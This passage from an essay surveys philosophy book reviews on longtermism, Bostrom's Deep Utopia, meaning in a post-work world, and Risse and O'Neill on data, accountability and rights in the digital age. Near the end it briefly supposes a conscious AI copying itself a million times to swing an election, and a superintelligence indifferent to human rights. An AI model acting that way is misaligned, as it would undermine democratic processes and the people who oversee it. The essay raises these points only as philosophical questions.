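MacAskill also argues that preventing a sufficiently good life is a moral loss. Bykvist thought this could more fairly be called revolutionary, and pointed out that it doesn't follow from the claim that future people count. If we clean up a river, we make things better for whoever lives beside it in a century. But on Bykvist's view, creating an extra happy person doesn't make that person better off, because nobody can be better off existing than never existing. Common-sense morality is largely about making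 things better for people and not making them worse, so MacAskill is asking for a large revision to it.

MacAskill tentatively goes further and treats the value of a population as the sum of its members' wellbeing, perhaps counting only the amount by which each life exceeds some positive level. Bykvist thought one chapter was too little to persuade readers who were new to the subject and not already drawn to utilitarianism, though he didn't say the view was wrong. He wanted the book to show more clearly that rival theories also have serious problems. He still concluded that MacAskill had made a good case for longtermism.

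This dispute affects how much is at stake in AI risk. If future people count only when their existence isn't up to us, an AI that killed everyone would cause about 8 billion deaths, but the trillions of people who would never be born would add nothing to the loss. The deaths alone are reason enough to act on a risk of one in ten or one in 100, but they don't justify choosing a project that cuts the risk by one in a billion over saving 100 people, because the project would save only eight people in expectation.

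## What did reviewers say about life and politics after advanced AI?

Pummer and Bykvist asked how much we should do to protect humanity's future. The loss if we fail depends partly on how good that future would be. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) supposes that we develop superintelligence safely and use it well, and asks what the point of human life would then be. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, joked that Bostrom had moved from the existential threat of superintelligent AI to the "existentialist" one. Both assume that the transition has gone well, so the review doesn't assess the probability of catastrophe and is compatible with thinking that AI will probably kill us all.

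Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews often covers books on democracy and on meaning in life. In early 2026, for example, its mailing list announced reviews of Alexander Guerrero's *Lottocracy* and John Cottingham's *The Humane Perspective*. A title search found no review of John Danaher's *Automation and Utopia*, an earlier book on life without work, but the search could have missed one.

### When nobody needs your effort

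Bostrom distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which machines do virtually all paid jobs, from deep redundancy, in which they can do almost anything a person might do for a purpose better than the person can, including things people do to improve themselves. He calls a society that has reached deep redundancy post-instrumental.

Someone who loses a job to a machine can still exercise to get fit or study to learn Italian. In a post-instrumental society, she wouldn't need to do either, because tiny robots could condition her body while she slept and an AI could edit the language into her brain. Bostrom takes the brain editing seriously and analyses its prospects in a five-page handout with footnotes.

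Bostrom considers shallow redundancy a "relatively superficial" problem. He proposes solving it with a leisure culture, which would teach people to live well without jobs through the arts, sport, nature, games, conversation and spirituality. Hammerton noted that others had proposed this before, but he found Bostrom's version especially persuasive and liked its historical case studies.

Deep redundancy undermines part of that answer. A retired accountant who takes up the piano because she wants to play well would have a much quicker way to acquire that skill, though she would still have a reason to practise if she simply enjoys it.

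### Pleasure and artificial purpose

Bostrom is optimistic about life in deep utopia, partly because it could feel extraordinarily good. With enhanced minds and experiences designed by AI, people could have immense pleasure and encounter "heartrending beauty", which might make up for some lack of meaning in their lives.

They wouldn't have to be passive either, because AI could set them tasks hard enough to stretch their enhanced abilities. Bostrom calls this artificial purpose. Marathons already work a little like this. A runner could reach the finish by taxi, but the rules forbid it, and accepting them gives her a reason to run.

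Hammerton thought some people would be fully satisfied with such a life, while others would still ask what the point was if all human effort was redundant. The marathon suggests why they might disagree, since many runners are happy to spend a Sunday on a made-up goal but may not want every goal in their lives to be like that.

### Is it enough to love the good?

Bostrom's other ground for optimism is that life in deep utopia might be meaningful after all. He considers an obstacle to this view from Thaddeus Metz, a prominent philosopher of meaning in life. According to Hammerton, Metz's theory is that a life is meaningful only if it is oriented towards the good in a way that actually produces value. Bostrom accepts that life in deep utopia would not meet this requirement.

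If machines eradicated malaria, a woman who would have spent her career fighting it could be glad, but she would have contributed nothing to the result. Bostrom points out that she could still be a virtuous person who loves and appreciates the good around her. Deep utopia would give her better opportunities to do this than our world does. He asks why this isn't enough.

He then develops his own theory, "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose", on which producing good is not necessary for a meaningful life, because virtuously loving the good is another way to have one. Hammerton thought the theory combined familiar elements in a somewhat original way and deserved consideration, though he didn't find it groundbreaking.

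One problem is that a person today who loved the good but did nothing to promote it wouldn't seem to have an especially meaningful life. Bostrom could reply that this person is at fault because so many people need help, whereas nobody in deep utopia does. That would show that people in deep utopia aren't lazy, but a life can be blameless without being meaningful, so someone who finds Metz's requirement plausible has little reason to drop it. Metz seems to have enjoyed the book, since its page on Bostrom's website quotes him calling it brilliant and important.

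Bostrom may also have conceded too much to Metz. Hammerton says the problem arises if human effort is "entirely redundant", but in a post-instrumental society machines do *almost* everything better. A machine could read a girl a story better than her father could, but it can't take his place if she wants him to be the one reading. He would then still be producing something of value, which could give his life some meaning on Metz's theory. Hammerton doesn't discuss such cases, but they may include much of what people care about most.

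### What Hammerton found missing

Hammerton's most important objection is that Bostrom doesn't explain how to weigh pleasure against meaning. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a life in deep utopia scores 10 for pleasure and 2 for meaning, while an ordinary good life scores 5 and 6. Deep utopia scores higher, 12 to 11, if the two count equally, but the ordinary life scores higher, 17 to 14, if meaning counts double. Any claim that the pleasures of deep utopia compensate for a lack of meaning depends on such a weighting. Someone might also hold that a life needs a minimum of meaning that no amount of pleasure can replace.

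Hammerton also objected that Bostrom doesn't systematically defend his theory of meaning against its rivals. He replied on Bostrom's behalf that the book was never meant to go deeply into the technicalities of value theory. That reply works for the modest claim that life in deep utopia *could* be meaningful, which needs only one plausible theory. It doesn't help with the claim that the trade would be worth making, which needs the weighting that Bostrom leaves out.

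Bostrom gives two reasons in his opening pages for caring about the subject now. Civilisation seems to be approaching a critical juncture at which we will have to choose what kind of future we want, and extreme cases can work as a "philosophical particle accelerator" that separates our values into their basic parts. Hammerton thought these were excellent points but complained that Bostrom never came back to them, so many readers might remain unconvinced that deep redundancy deserved so much attention.

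Bostrom could have used the particle accelerator by asking a jogger whether she would accept the robots that exercise her body overnight. Whether she would then give up running would show if she valued being fit or something about the run itself. In ordinary life running gives her both, so she may never have had to find out which she valued.

The point about a critical juncture is harder to develop. If Metz is right, we might have a reason to keep some important tasks for people. But if we stopped machines from curing a disease so that doctors could feel useful, patients would stay sick to preserve the doctors' sense of purpose. A defender of this policy would have to show that meaning justifies that harm, which again requires a view about how to weigh different values.

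The book's form is part of the problem. It runs to 525 pages and has no conventional conclusion. Bostrom presents it as a week of lectures by an older version of himself, with handouts, allegorical readings, a blackout and a meddling dean. Three friends gatecrash the lectures and discuss them afterwards at the public baths. Hammerton mostly enjoyed this but called it "a worthwhile but not wholly successful experiment". He warned that readers expecting the power and focus of *Superintelligence* would be disappointed.

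### Who should control the data?

Bostrom assumes that humanity has already dealt with the political challenges of advanced AI. Mathias Risse's *Political Theory of the Digital Age*, which Linda Eggert reviewed for NDPR in January 2025, is about those challenges. In the opening of her review, reprinted by Philosophy News, Eggert argues that Risse is more deeply concerned with the ambitions of political philosophy itself than with where AI might take us. Risse thinks political philosophers must pay more attention to how algorithms now affect what we read, whom we date and how much of reality we see. Eggert calls Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, one of the book's "patron saints", and quotes his warning that we won't get the right answers unless we ask the right questions.

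Outside NDPR, Kehlenbach agreed that we are in "dire need" of a political theory of technology. The review, *Hyperconnectivity and Its Discontents*, covers both Risse's book and one by Rogers Brubaker.

Risse sits on NDPR's board and has written for the journal since at least 2016, when he reviewed a *Bloomsbury Companion to Political Philosophy*. He directs Harvard's Carr-Ryan Center for Human Rights. Stanford University's profile of his reviewer, Linda Eggert, lists a past fellowship in technology and human rights at Harvard's Carr Center. Readers may want to take these connections into account, though they don't show that Eggert went easy on the book, and specialists in a small field often know each other.

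One of Risse's main proposals is that people should, by default, collectively control the patterns that companies find in data about large numbers of them. Risse (2023), in *Brave New World Political Philosophy and AI*, a short piece about the book, argues for this on the grounds that people generate these patterns collectively. Individuals' claims, liberties and protections would then be worked out.

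A record of one person's journey to work is of little use to anyone else, but a city could use a million such records to work out where it needs a new railway line. No single commuter can claim to have produced that knowledge, which makes collective control more natural than private ownership, whether by the commuters or by the company whose app collects the records. But a government could use the same records to find out who attends protests, so it would be dangerous to hand over control before the individual protections that Risse leaves for the next step were in place.

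### Who is accountable for what people read online?

People might instead protect themselves by refusing to share their data. Risse doesn't expect this to work. In his NDPR review of *A Philosopher Looks at Digital Communication*, a short book by the philosopher Onora O'Neill, he agreed with her that nobody has time to study all the consent declarations that digital life involves. He also thought that better digital literacy was important but could not come close to solving the problem. If consent gives so little protection, the case for collective control becomes stronger.

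O'Neill's main concern is accountability. Socrates worried that written words could "roam around" without an author present to answer questions. Printing made it easier for words to circulate this way, but societies gradually made printers and publishers responsible for maintaining standards. Journalists could normally become influential only if readers knew who they were. Digital messages travel much faster and come from far more people, and their origin is often hard to trace. O'Neill therefore wants at least the people who shape communication to be identifiable.

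Risse added that many platforms are free because advertisers pay for them, so the public sphere in effect goes to the highest bidder, who often remains unknown. He also noted that influential computer scientists thought software was getting closer to communicating like a sophisticated person. Such software would make O'Neill's demand harder to meet, because a reader who learns that a program wrote a message still has to find out who was running the program. Identification can also harm dissidents, who may need to hide from the governments they criticise. O'Neill's focus on people who shape communication, rather than on everyone who posts, reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

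The two philosophers disagreed more about human rights. O'Neill thought that we lose too much if we reduce ethics to rights. Human rights cover privacy and freedom of expression, but we also want people to be honest, civil and tactful, and these are not mainly things that individuals can demand. Risse accepted that we need to talk more about duties or responsibility, but he thought that doing so would answer much of O'Neill's criticism of rights.

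Risse judged that the book offered specialists little that was new but assessed the situation very well. He thought it could have covered some other topics, including deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos made with AI. People had used video for decades to settle disputes about what happened, and he feared that losing this check could undermine trust between citizens in a democracy.

### Rights against a superior intelligence

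Risse's own book relies heavily on rights. Its chapter *The Fourth Generation of Human Rights* (Risse 2023) starts from the novelist H. G. Wells, who campaigned for a universal declaration of human rights and put more emphasis on knowledge than the 1948 declaration eventually did. Risse argues that digital life intrudes so much on what we know, and on what others know about us, that we need stronger epistemic rights (rights concerned with knowledge). He places them in a new generation of human rights that would strengthen the existing ones.

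*The Fourth Generation of Human Rights*, an earlier working paper by Risse with the same main title, proposes a right to exercise "genuinely human intelligence". Risse thinks we would need this right in Life 3.0, the physicist Max Tegmark's term for life that can redesign its own body as well as its mind. He argues that if we can show that human life has meaning in a universe that doesn't care about us, we can also justify this right against nonhuman intelligent life. He says we must hope that such arguments can persuade a superior intelligence.

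That is a lot to hope for, because a superintelligence could understand the argument perfectly and still not care about it. If McDermott was right that a robot's values are easy to rewrite, intelligence doesn't guarantee good values. O'Neill's emphasis on duties is useful here because a right protects people only if someone has a duty to respect it and will do so, and nobody may be able to compel a superintelligence. Governments can still compel the companies that would build one, so Risse's right might do more good as a legal limit on those companies.

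Even if the right worked, it would not solve Bostrom's problem, because leaving people free to think for themselves would not make their thinking necessary.

In the piece about his book, Risse also says we may one day have to accept that AI is conscious and rethink our moral and political lives. He says this might take decades or centuries, or never happen, but that philosophers shouldn't wait until it is clearly on the way. An early start would help with questions such as voting. If conscious programs were entitled to vote, one that could copy itself a million times overnight could swing an election, and agreeing on a fair rule would be much harder once the copies existed.
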